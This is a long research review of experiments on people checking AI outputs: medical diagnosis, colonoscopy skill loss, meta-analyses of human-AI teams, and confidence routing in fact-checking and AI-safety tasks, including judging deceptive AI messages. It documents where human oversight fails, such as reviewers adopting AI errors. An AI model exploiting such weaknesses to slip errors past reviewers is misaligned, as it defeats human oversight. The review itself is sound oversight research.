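The later trials overturn the finding that doctors gain almost nothing from a language model. The gains were much larger, but doctors using the model still did no better than the model alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored highest when they saw the model's answer first.

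Doctors also need the advice in a form they can use. In a 2026 radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the format of the model's advice strongly affected how much it helped doctors. Neither the model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses significantly raised their accuracy.

### What doctors may still add

On written cases, doctors had already lost their overall lead by the end of 2023. Later trials are weaker evidence of how quickly doctors' remaining contribution is shrinking, because they used GPT-4 again or GPT-4o. They mainly show that doctors can learn to make better use of models of roughly that strength. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, found the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, in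 67% of early emergency-room cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for physicians. Newer models have since overtaken o1.

The Pakistani trial offers the best evidence that doctors could still correct a language model. Although GPT-4o alone scored higher overall, doctors did better in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. A router could send such cases to doctors if it recognised them in advance. But the researchers identified the pattern after seeing the scores, and doctors would have scored higher on some cases by luck.

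Tests on written cases also skip much of a doctor's work. Clinicians had already questioned and examined the patients, chosen which details to record and summarised them for the model. A doctor at the bedside may notice that a patient is confused or is playing down a symptom, and a model that receives only the notes cannot correct for what they leave out. In the chest X-ray experiment, too, the radiologists were useful because they had information the AI lacked. That advantage lasts only as long as the AI lacks the information. Hospitals can give models the patient's records, and researchers have begun to test models that listen to the consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a system that made suggestions while doctors questioned simulated patients. The study found signs of over-reliance even in this setting.

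### Whether doctors who rely on AI lose skill

A doctor can catch an AI's mistake only by noticing something the AI missed, and that ability may fade without practice. The best measurements of this come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps before they can turn into cancer. AI systems analyze the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

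*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. When working without AI, experienced doctors found adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth. If doctors became equally worse at spotting the polyps that the AI misses, the share of its errors that they correct (*c* in the break-even formula) would also fall by about a fifth. But the study was observational, and a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the decline.

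Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. These are the shares of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
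|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After losing it, neither group performed significantly better or worse than before using it.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors might regain any lost skill after they stop using AI. If so, the Polish result matters more for human review, because a reviewer works with the AI every day. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

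The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had on average about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a decline. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

AI might even build skill in doctors who are still training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without AI. Those who had trained with it later did better when working independently, but the study looked back at only six people, so differences in talent or teaching could easily account for the result.

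## Pooled experiments: two meta-analyses of people working with AI

Medical studies of human review have different results partly because each one tests a particular AI on particular cases. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Researchers often convert each result to Hedges' *g* to put accuracy, speed and quality on one scale. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary, with a correction for small samples.

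By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The same change in accuracy can produce different values of *g*, depending on how much individual scores vary. If reviewers lower an AI's accuracy by 4 points, *g* is −0.4 when the standard deviation of individual scores is 10 points and −0.2 when it is 20.

### Teams gain when the human is stronger

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Teams did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07.

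The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which did better alone. In the 249 effect sizes where the AI did better, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In the 121 where people did better, the combination performed better than people alone (*g* = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), which used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy for different tasks:

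| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Team against the better party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |

The AI was 73% accurate on both tasks, so to break even on either one, reviewers had to correct its errors at 2.7 times the rate at which they spoiled its right answers. The team reached 90% on the bird images, so reviewers must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors. On the hotel reviews, they must have spoiled at least 4 of every 73 right answers, and more if they corrected any errors. The team failed there because people were much worse at that task, where they scored little better than chance, and not because the AI was more accurate.

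Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Another likely reason is that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Giving one's own answer too much weight, as the radiologists did with chest X-rays, hurts the result a lot when the AI is better at the task, but only a little otherwise.

Results also seemed to depend on the type of task. On decision tasks, where people choose among options or give a number, teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.27). On creation tasks, which call for open-ended responses such as writing, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19). MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the research, presented creative work as the most promising area for teams.

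That conclusion is based on only 34 effect sizes, and the interval around their average runs from −0.09 to 0.48. People also seem to have outperformed the AI in many of these tasks, since teams beat the AI by more (*g* = 1.07) than they beat people alone (*g* = 0.52). The gain may therefore reflect how weak the AI was at creative work between 2020 and 2023, rather than anything special about that work.

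### Learning from feedback

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference in the 2024 data. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that participants had little chance to learn how to use this information. In the typical study, people judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practicing or finding out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included such feedback in any experimental condition.

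Berger and colleagues re-analysed the same data with this in mind. Teams that received explanations without feedback did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). Teams that received both averaged 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped their teams.

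If feedback helps, the laboratory results may underestimate people who get it within days, such as weather forecasters. The results would be a better guide to bail decisions, where judges get no feedback on the defendants they detain.

### AutoAnalysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The earlier experiments had mostly used other kinds of AI, and the two sets of studies hardly overlap. These are the main results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

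| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team against human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for that comparison | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team against the better party | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for that comparison | 370 | 171 |

Generative AI helped people about as much as the older systems had, and teams again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. But only 54 of the 451 newer experiments tested the AI alone, and all 171 effect sizes for the comparison with the better of the two come from those 54. The other 397 experiments can't show whether the AI would have done better or much worse without human help.

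AI agents carry out nearly every stage of the analysis. They started with 1,759 records from databases and earlier reviews, then followed citations to and from the papers they accepted until they had 15,495 records. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra read those papers, accepted 420 and extracted their results. The agents repeat the search on a schedule, so the totals change as new studies come out.

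The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but say these checks were too small for a formal test of reliability. They also had an agent built on a competing model, Claude Fable 5.1, recheck 30 papers per stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-paper decisions, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data.

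These audits provide only modest reassurance. The pipeline rejected most papers, so an auditor that rejected everything would be expected to agree with about 84% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-paper decisions. The disagreements were less worrying than that comparison suggests, because they involved borderline cases or papers that the auditing agent could not open. Finding no extraction errors in 30 papers is also consistent with errors in almost one paper in ten.

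### Dividing the work

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI both worked on the whole task. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in the 2026 data when the two handled different parts of the task, whether the pair was compared with people alone (*p* = 0.005) or with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*p* = 0.031).

The 2024 meta-analysis had only three experiments of this kind, but they show how dividing the work can help:

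- Lee and colleagues (2021) had physical therapists review an AI's analysis of each patient and give feedback on particular features. The AI then made the final assessment. This process was 93% accurate, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists alone.
- Hemmer and colleagues (2023) trained a model to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify them. It kept the images on which it expected to do better and sent the rest to a person. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone.
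- Lai and colleagues (2022) had an AI draft summaries of online posts for people to edit. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, which was better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

The human-AI teams in Lee's and Hemmer's studies gained even though the AI was stronger than the people. In Hemmer's experiment, people did not have to judge when to override the AI, because the model assigned the work. Dividing the labour can also fail, as it did with the summaries, perhaps because editing a mediocre draft kept people from writing something better.

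The statistical evidence for dividing the work is still weak. The researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. If ten unrelated features had no effect, chance would produce at least one *p*-value of 0.031 or lower about 27% of the time. Experimenters may also be more likely to divide a task when they already know that people and AI are good at different parts of it.

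### Whether the losses are growing

The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 does not establish that human help is becoming less useful as AI improves. The two intervals overlap, and if the true averages were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. The drop also disappears when the researchers leave out unusual results, which changes the 2024 estimate to −0.25 and the 2026 estimate to −0.20.

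Within the 2024 meta-analysis, the results actually improved with the year of publication:

| Year | Team against the better party | Team against human alone | Team against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.56 | 0.64 | −0.21 |
| 2021 | −0.47 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| 2022 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 2023 (to June) | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues thought researchers might have become better at designing teams that work. But in the table, the teams' advantage over people hardly changed between 2021 and 2022, while their result against the AI rose by almost a full point. This suggests a less encouraging explanation, that the later experiments probably more often paired people with an AI weaker than themselves, which is when teams tend to gain.

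A change in the mix of experiments could also lower the average. The AI was the stronger party in 67% of the effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis. If that share rose to 81%, and teams kept averaging −0.54 with a stronger AI and 0.46 with a weaker one, the overall average would be about −0.35, even if reviewers had become no worse at reviewing. Such a shift is likely as AI overtakes people on more tasks, but we can't tell from the published averages whether it explains the difference between the two analyses. The tasks also changed, and in the newer experiments people and AI performed about equally well on creation tasks.

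Publication delays make the results a poor guide to current models. AutoAnalysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which often appear long after the experiments. Goh and colleagues, for example, published their GPT-4 trial almost a year after testing the doctors. Most of the experiments in AutoAnalysis probably used models far weaker than the ones that read the papers. To measure a trend, researchers would need to repeat the same tasks with similar people as new models come out.

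### Whether the better party is a fair baseline

Both meta-analyses compare the team with whichever scored higher, the people alone or the AI alone. This biases the comparison slightly against teams, because either one can score higher by luck. Suppose people, an AI and their team all have the same true accuracy, and 50 people work alone in each experiment. In some experiments, those people will happen to score above their true level and become the baseline. If the AI's score is exact, the team's average *g* would be about −0.06, even though the team is no less accurate than either. The bias shrinks when one is clearly stronger, so it cannot explain most of the teams' losses to a stronger AI.

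A more practical objection is that an organisation may not know beforehand whether the human or the AI is better. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* notes that complementarity can only be calculated once the right answers are known. In the 2024 data, teams trailed the better party by 0.23 but beat the worse one by 1.14. Choosing between the human and the AI by coin toss would therefore have produced worse results on average than using a team. On these figures, choosing one party beats using a team only if the choice is right more than about 83% of the time. This is a rough calculation because the averages combine very different tasks. A pilot test can often identify the better party, and the choice becomes easier as the AI's lead grows.

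The baseline can also be too easy for teams to beat. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team can beat both parties on average and still fail to use the best available answer in many cases. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the team's 83 right answers beat the AI's 80 but fell short of the 88 an ideal router would have reached.

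A reviewer of an early version of the 2024 paper raised a different problem in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The reviewer argued that either the person or the AI is usually better on average, so working together is unlikely to improve average performance. Institutions keep people involved in high-stakes work because they worry about rare errors, and even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system.

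Vaccaro and colleagues replied that many individual experiments had found significant gains, and they named five papers. They also recommended that researchers consider how serious different errors are. Their data partly support the point about individual experiments. Among decision tasks scored for accuracy, 140 of 315 effect sizes (44%) favoured the team over the better party, though some of these gains must be due to chance. The reply does less to answer the concern about rare errors, because an experiment in which each person judges 30 cases will seldom include a mistake that the AI makes once in a thousand.

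Newer studies also found gains. Campagner and colleagues found complementarity in three of the seven clinical settings they examined. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested people and a language model on stock-ordering problems, where both started from a conventional algorithm's recommendations. People who also saw the language model's suggestions scored 0.534 on average, about 10% above the 0.484 scored by the better of the two working separately.

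However, a gain on the questions in an experiment may not carry over to new questions. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* re-analysed the data from Bansal and colleagues, one of the five papers that Vaccaro and colleagues named, and treated the questions as a sample from a larger set. The teams' advantage over the better of the person and the AI working alone held up in two tasks on judging the sentiment of a text, but not in one that used logic questions from the American law school admission test. The inventory result may not carry over either, because the experiment used only three problems and its significance test accounted for chance differences between participants but not between problems.

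In the main experiment in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, 667 people answered 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, but people who could talk with GPT-4o did better than the model alone. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, unlike the people in Bansal's experiments, who received fixed advice. In a conversation, people can challenge an answer or ask the model to try another approach, which may be why these teams gained from a stronger AI when many others did not.

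## Fact-checking the answers of a language model

In the pooled experiments, people and AI tended to do better when they handled different parts of a task. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided fact-checking this way in a study first posted in October 2025. The combination did better than either the people or the AI alone, even though the AI was clearly the better fact-checker. The team also measured how the results changed as the people gained experience, which most studies of human review do not do.

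The test set had 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority view as the right answer.

Next, 475 people recruited online judged the same sentences. They could search the web but had no AI help. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and taking the majority vote raised accuracy to 80.6% (an appendix to the paper gives 84.7%). The AI rater scored 87.7%.

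### Routing by confidence

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained further on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, assessed each claim and gave an overall verdict. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and the researchers used this variation to measure its confidence:

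1. The AI checked each sentence 50 times.
2. Software discarded the attempts that broke the required format, which left about 33 on average.
3. The most common verdict among the remaining attempts became the AI's answer.
4. The share of attempts that agreed with this verdict became its confidence. With only two possible verdicts, confidence could not fall below 0.5.
5. If confidence was above 0.62, the AI's answer stood. Otherwise, the raters' majority vote replaced it.

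If the AI called a sentence accurate in 30 of 33 attempts, confidence would be 0.91 and its answer would stand. If it did so in only 19, confidence would be 0.58 and the sentence would go to human raters. The raters judged the sentences without seeing the AI's answers, so they never had to decide whether to override it.

The AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human vote on 71.3%. The total can be rebuilt from these figures:

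| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 1,513 | not used |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | about 169 | about 200 |

The AI alone was right on about 1,682 sentences, or 87.7%. With routing, the total rose to 1,513 + 200 = 1,713, or 89.3%, which matches the result Jain and colleagues report. The match also confirms that the 71.3% is the accuracy of a majority vote. Individual raters in a later experiment were right on 67.3% of the same 280 sentences, and using one of their ratings per sentence would have raised the total to only about 88.7%.

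Routing worked because the AI's accuracy fell sharply as its confidence fell, while human accuracy fell less. But it raised overall accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, or about 30 sentences. The AI made about 236 errors, and around 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so no human rating could correct them. Even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

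The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so 89.3% is probably a little too high. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on that exact threshold. A later round with new human ratings reached 90.3% at the same threshold. That round reused the sentences and the AI's confidence scores, so it does not show how well the threshold would work on new sentences.

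### What to show the raters

The researchers next tested whether the AI could help people check the sentences it was unsure about. People were already more accurate than the AI on these sentences, so its help could easily have made them less accurate. The researchers divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and eight saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotations ("evidence"), reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not.

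These are the most informative results for the 280 low-confidence sentences. All are for individual ratings:

| Shown to raters | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Everything except confidence | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure is calculated from the other two in its row.)

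Raters who saw everything except the AI's confidence gained the most when its verdict was right and lost the most when it was wrong. Verdicts with reasoning or a confidence score caused significant over-reliance. Evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who see only the quotation have to reach their own conclusion.

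Search results alone made almost no difference. The opposing cases did not cause over-reliance, but they did not help either, perhaps because they gave raters so much to read.

The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that showing quotations helps. Of the nine kinds of assistance, only search results with evidence significantly improved overall accuracy (*p* = 0.023). If none of the nine had an effect, at least one comparison would still show a result that strong by chance up to about one time in five. In a related test that paid raters a bonus for accuracy, those with evidence scored 72.4% and those without it scored 68.9%, which was not a significant difference. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the AI's verdicts.

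Other experiments suggest that evidence and verdicts affect people differently. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. The researchers had planted errors in about 30% of the answers. Participants accepted 71.5% of the answers when they saw the full article, 64.7% when they saw three relevant passages and 86.5% when they saw an AI explanation of the answer.

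Combined with the groups' overall accuracy, these rates imply that people caught about 74% of the wrong answers when given the article, 81% when given the passages and 40% when given the explanation. The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Participants, however, believed that a different AI was checking whether the answer was correct.

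But people who saw the passages also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 2% for people who saw explanations. Overall accuracy was therefore similar, at 83.1% with passages and 80.8% with explanations. If the AI's accuracy rose from 70% to 95% and people kept rejecting right and wrong answers at the same rates, those with passages would score about 84%, while those with explanations would score about 95%, roughly the same as the AI alone. Evidence without a verdict is therefore most useful for answers that are likely to be wrong, and routing selects those answers before anyone sees the evidence.

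An explanation may do less harm if people are thinking about whether the AI is reliable. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Participants could always open the two documents behind the verdict, and they named these as the most useful information whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less often when they also had a written explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), apparently discussing the same experiment, reports that people did not rely more on wrong advice when they had explanations based on the evidence than when they had none. The researchers had worded the decision so that participants would evaluate the AI as well as the claim, which may have made them more critical.

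### How much the evidence added

To get enough ratings for majority votes, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only test with 264 people. Individual ratings were right on 75.1% of the 280 low-confidence sentences, and majority votes on 84.5%. (This 75.1% is unrelated to the identical figure for unaided raters on all 1,918 sentences.) Using the majority votes for these sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. The votes were right on about 67 more sentences than the AI, which accounts for the 3.5-point gain to within rounding.

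The evidence probably explains only part of the increase from 89.3% to 91.3%. The repeat was open to people who had taken part before, so some were more experienced than the original raters, and it had no new unaided group for comparison. The ten-group experiment is a fairer test because its groups worked at the same time. There, evidence raised individual accuracy by 6 points on the 280 sentences, which would raise accuracy across all 1,918 by only about 0.9 points.

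Evidence did not save time either. Every kind of assistance made raters slower than working unaided, and search results and evidence were among the kinds that slowed them most. Passages did save time in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, but the alternative there was searching a whole article.

### What changed with practice

The researchers later ran another round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience from this project and from other teams' fact-checking tasks. The accuracy of individual raters working unaided rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, it rose from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment to 74.1%.

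These are the totals after routing, all based on majority votes:

| Source of ratings for low-confidence sentences | Total accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| First round, unaided | 89.3% |
| Repeat test, with evidence | 91.3% |
| Later round, unaided | 90.3% |
| Later round, with evidence | 90.5% |
| Later round, with everything except confidence | 89.3% |
| Later round, with the full AI output | 88.9% |

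Practised raters did about equally well with and without evidence. Seeing the full AI output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI was right on only 60.5% of those sentences, so raters who are usually right lose more accuracy by following it than beginners do. Routing sentences to people who saw the full output still did better than using the AI alone.

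Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" because help that suits beginners can become useless or harmful as they improve. A company that tested its review process once and then left it unchanged could make its best reviewers worse.

However, the AI's verdicts and confidence scores on the 1,918 sentences stayed the same between rounds, so the later results show only what happens when the raters change, not how long people would remain useful as AI improves.

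A better AI would probably reduce the gain from routing by leaving fewer sentences for people to check. If its confidence stayed well calibrated, it would still be right on only about 60% of the sentences below the threshold, but there would be fewer of them. With 70 such sentences instead of 280 and the same human lead on each, the gain would fall from 1.6 points to 0.4. The remaining sentences might also be harder for people. (Jain and colleagues expect human oversight to remain necessary partly for reasons other than accuracy.)

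It is also unclear whether practice caused the improvement. The researchers compared rounds instead of tracking individual raters, so later rounds may have gone better because weaker raters dropped out. Raters could also search the web, and better search tools might have helped them.

The kind of experience people get probably matters too. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake over four weeks. In each session they also discussed some items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer. These conversations raised accuracy on the discussed items by 21%, but by week four, unaided accuracy on new items straight after the conversations had fallen by 15.3%. Unaided accuracy before the conversations did not change significantly, so the study is weak evidence of a lasting loss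 of skill, but it also shows no significant improvement in people's own judgment after four weeks of being told the right answer.

### How far the result extends

These gains all come from one task and one AI rater, which was built on a model that is now well out of date. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from similar routing on a more varied set of tasks.

In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Sophie Bridgers explained that the team deliberately chose crowd workers who were weaker than the AI, which was itself weaker than expert fact-checkers. The experiments therefore show that even non-experts could improve on this AI, and probably understate how much experts could have added.

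Experts can sometimes benefit from AI verdicts like those that misled crowd workers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. Working alone, the specialists correctly judged 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims. They then reviewed the verdicts and reasons of an AI agent that was right on about 73% of the claims, and their accuracy rose to about 80%. They corrected roughly half of the agent's errors and rejected only 8% of its correct answers.

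After two more rounds with stronger agents, the specialists reached 90.9%. Answering before they saw the AI's verdict may have helped them resist its mistakes. Errors may also have been easier to recognise because the researchers had planted them in most of the test claims. AI agents that reviewed one another's verdicts also improved on the agent they were reviewing, so the reviewer did not have to be human.

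The specialists' poor unaided score also raises doubts about using human judgments as the standard for fact-checking. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. Jain and colleagues used three trained fact-checkers per sentence and found the labels very accurate when they reviewed some themselves. But if 6.7% of the labels on the 280 low-confidence sentences were wrong, that would be about 19 sentences, which is large compared with a net gain of 30. Some apparent human successes could then be cases where the crowd and the trained fact-checkers made the same mistake and the AI was right.

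## Reviewing AI answers across many kinds of task

Jain led two later studies that tested methods like those in the fact-checking study on many kinds of task. They are not independent of that study, but the teams hoped to find gains and mostly did not, which makes their results easier to believe.

### A gain of four questions

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, on the 1,886 varied items described earlier. The model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. Three to five people also answered each question. They could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so AI may have influenced some of the human answers.

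The researchers dropped one set of 300 factual questions because the model got 98.3% of that set's test questions right. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to fit their routing rules and the other 952 to measure accuracy. On those 952, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and the human majority scored 49.9%. The human majority was right and the model wrong on 85 questions (8.9%), so an ideal router, which would pick the correct answer whenever either had it, would have scored 77.8%.

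The best real routing rules scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or four questions, above the AI alone. According to the published counts, one of these rules used the human answer on nine of the 85 questions where only people were right, so it must also have used a wrong human answer on about five that the AI had right. If routing made no difference, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as nine to five about four times in ten.

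Xu and colleagues put the study's statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect that really exists, at 5.4%. A standard test reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none, so this study was barely more likely to detect a real gain of 0.4 points than to report an effect by accident. Xu and colleagues had planned for an effect like the 1.6-point gain from routing in the fact-checking study, and calculated that they would need 1,500 questions to detect it. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.2. This rules out the possibility that routing captured most of the 8.9 points available.

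The rules failed because the AI's confidence was a poor indicator of which questions people could help with. It averaged 0.77 to 0.81 on questions the AI got right, 0.65 on those that only people got right, and 0.52 on those that neither did. Rules that sent people the questions with the lowest confidence therefore mostly sent them questions they couldn't answer either. Even a confidence threshold chosen with knowledge of the test results would have reached only 69.5%.

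### Safety tasks, with people and AI nearly level

Shi and colleagues followed in October 2026 with a study of 3,957 items related to AI safety. Participants judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction or whether an AI's message was deceptive. The 416 participants, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements. The most common answer among three people counted as the human answer. The AI models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

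People scored 62.5% without help and Sonnet scored 65.3%. These are the outcomes in both studies, with Sonnet as the AI in the second:

| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| Only the AI right (risk) | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Only people right (opportunity) | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Neither right | 22.2% | 22.0% |

The figures in the second column are consistent. Sonnet's score is 49.8 + 15.5 = 65.3, the human score is 49.8 + 12.7 = 62.5, and the oracle accuracy is 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0. In both studies, no router could have helped with the 22% of items that neither side got right.

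### Help that made people agree with the AI's mistakes

Both studies also tested whether AI assistance made people better reviewers. On questions where the model had low confidence, Xu and colleagues showed participants its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But the improvement came mainly on questions the AI got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On those it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be due to chance.

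The researchers also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people only about the parts the AI was unsure of. This seemed to help with questions that required looking up several facts, but it failed on all 17 low-confidence questions about deception. In one case, the AI broke a conversation about gardening into ten gardening questions, none of which asked whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

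Shi and colleagues revised both methods. One group of raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, without its confidence. Another worked through subtasks written by Gemini, with an explanation of how each related to the overall question. Total accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the subtasks, but people became much worse at correcting the AI:

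| Help, and the AI it came from | Accuracy where that AI was wrong | Change where it was right |
|---|---|---|
| List of answers, Sonnet | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks, Gemini | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

With the list of answers, the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7.1% of all items. A reviewer who saw the list would look almost as accurate as one who didn't, but would catch little more than half as many of Sonnet's errors.

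Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people to them at random, so the assisted raters might have been less able. But that would tend to lower their accuracy everywhere, and their accuracy rose where the AI was right. A stronger objection is that the assistants had no web search, while the models used for comparison did on the factual tasks. An assistant that could search might have misled people less.

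The raters also had little practice working independently. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtask answers beforehand, so people mostly reviewed its work. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the list included the right one, people who picked from the list rarely found it. On the task about deceptive messages, they found it 11% of the time.

### Why routing still captured so little

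Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. For each combination, they picked the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which biases the result in favor of routing, and compared it with the better of the person and the AI on that task. Routing still scored 0.3 points worse on average.

This is a demanding baseline, because it assumes somebody already knows which side is better at each task. Pooling all 3,163 test questions gives a slightly more favourable result. Sonnet alone scored 67.0% and unassisted people 64.6%, while the best routing between them scored 68.0%. The gain over Sonnet alone is statistically significant but amounts to about 29 questions, whereas an ideal router would have gained about 380.

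Nearly all of those 29 came from two factual tasks, one on cultural knowledge (about 18) and one on questions that need a web search (about 12). On the other tasks, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In the study by Xu and colleagues, three of the four extra right answers also came from web-search questions. Routing may therefore work best on the kind of question where Jain and colleagues first found a gain, perhaps because people can look up the answer when the AI is unsure.

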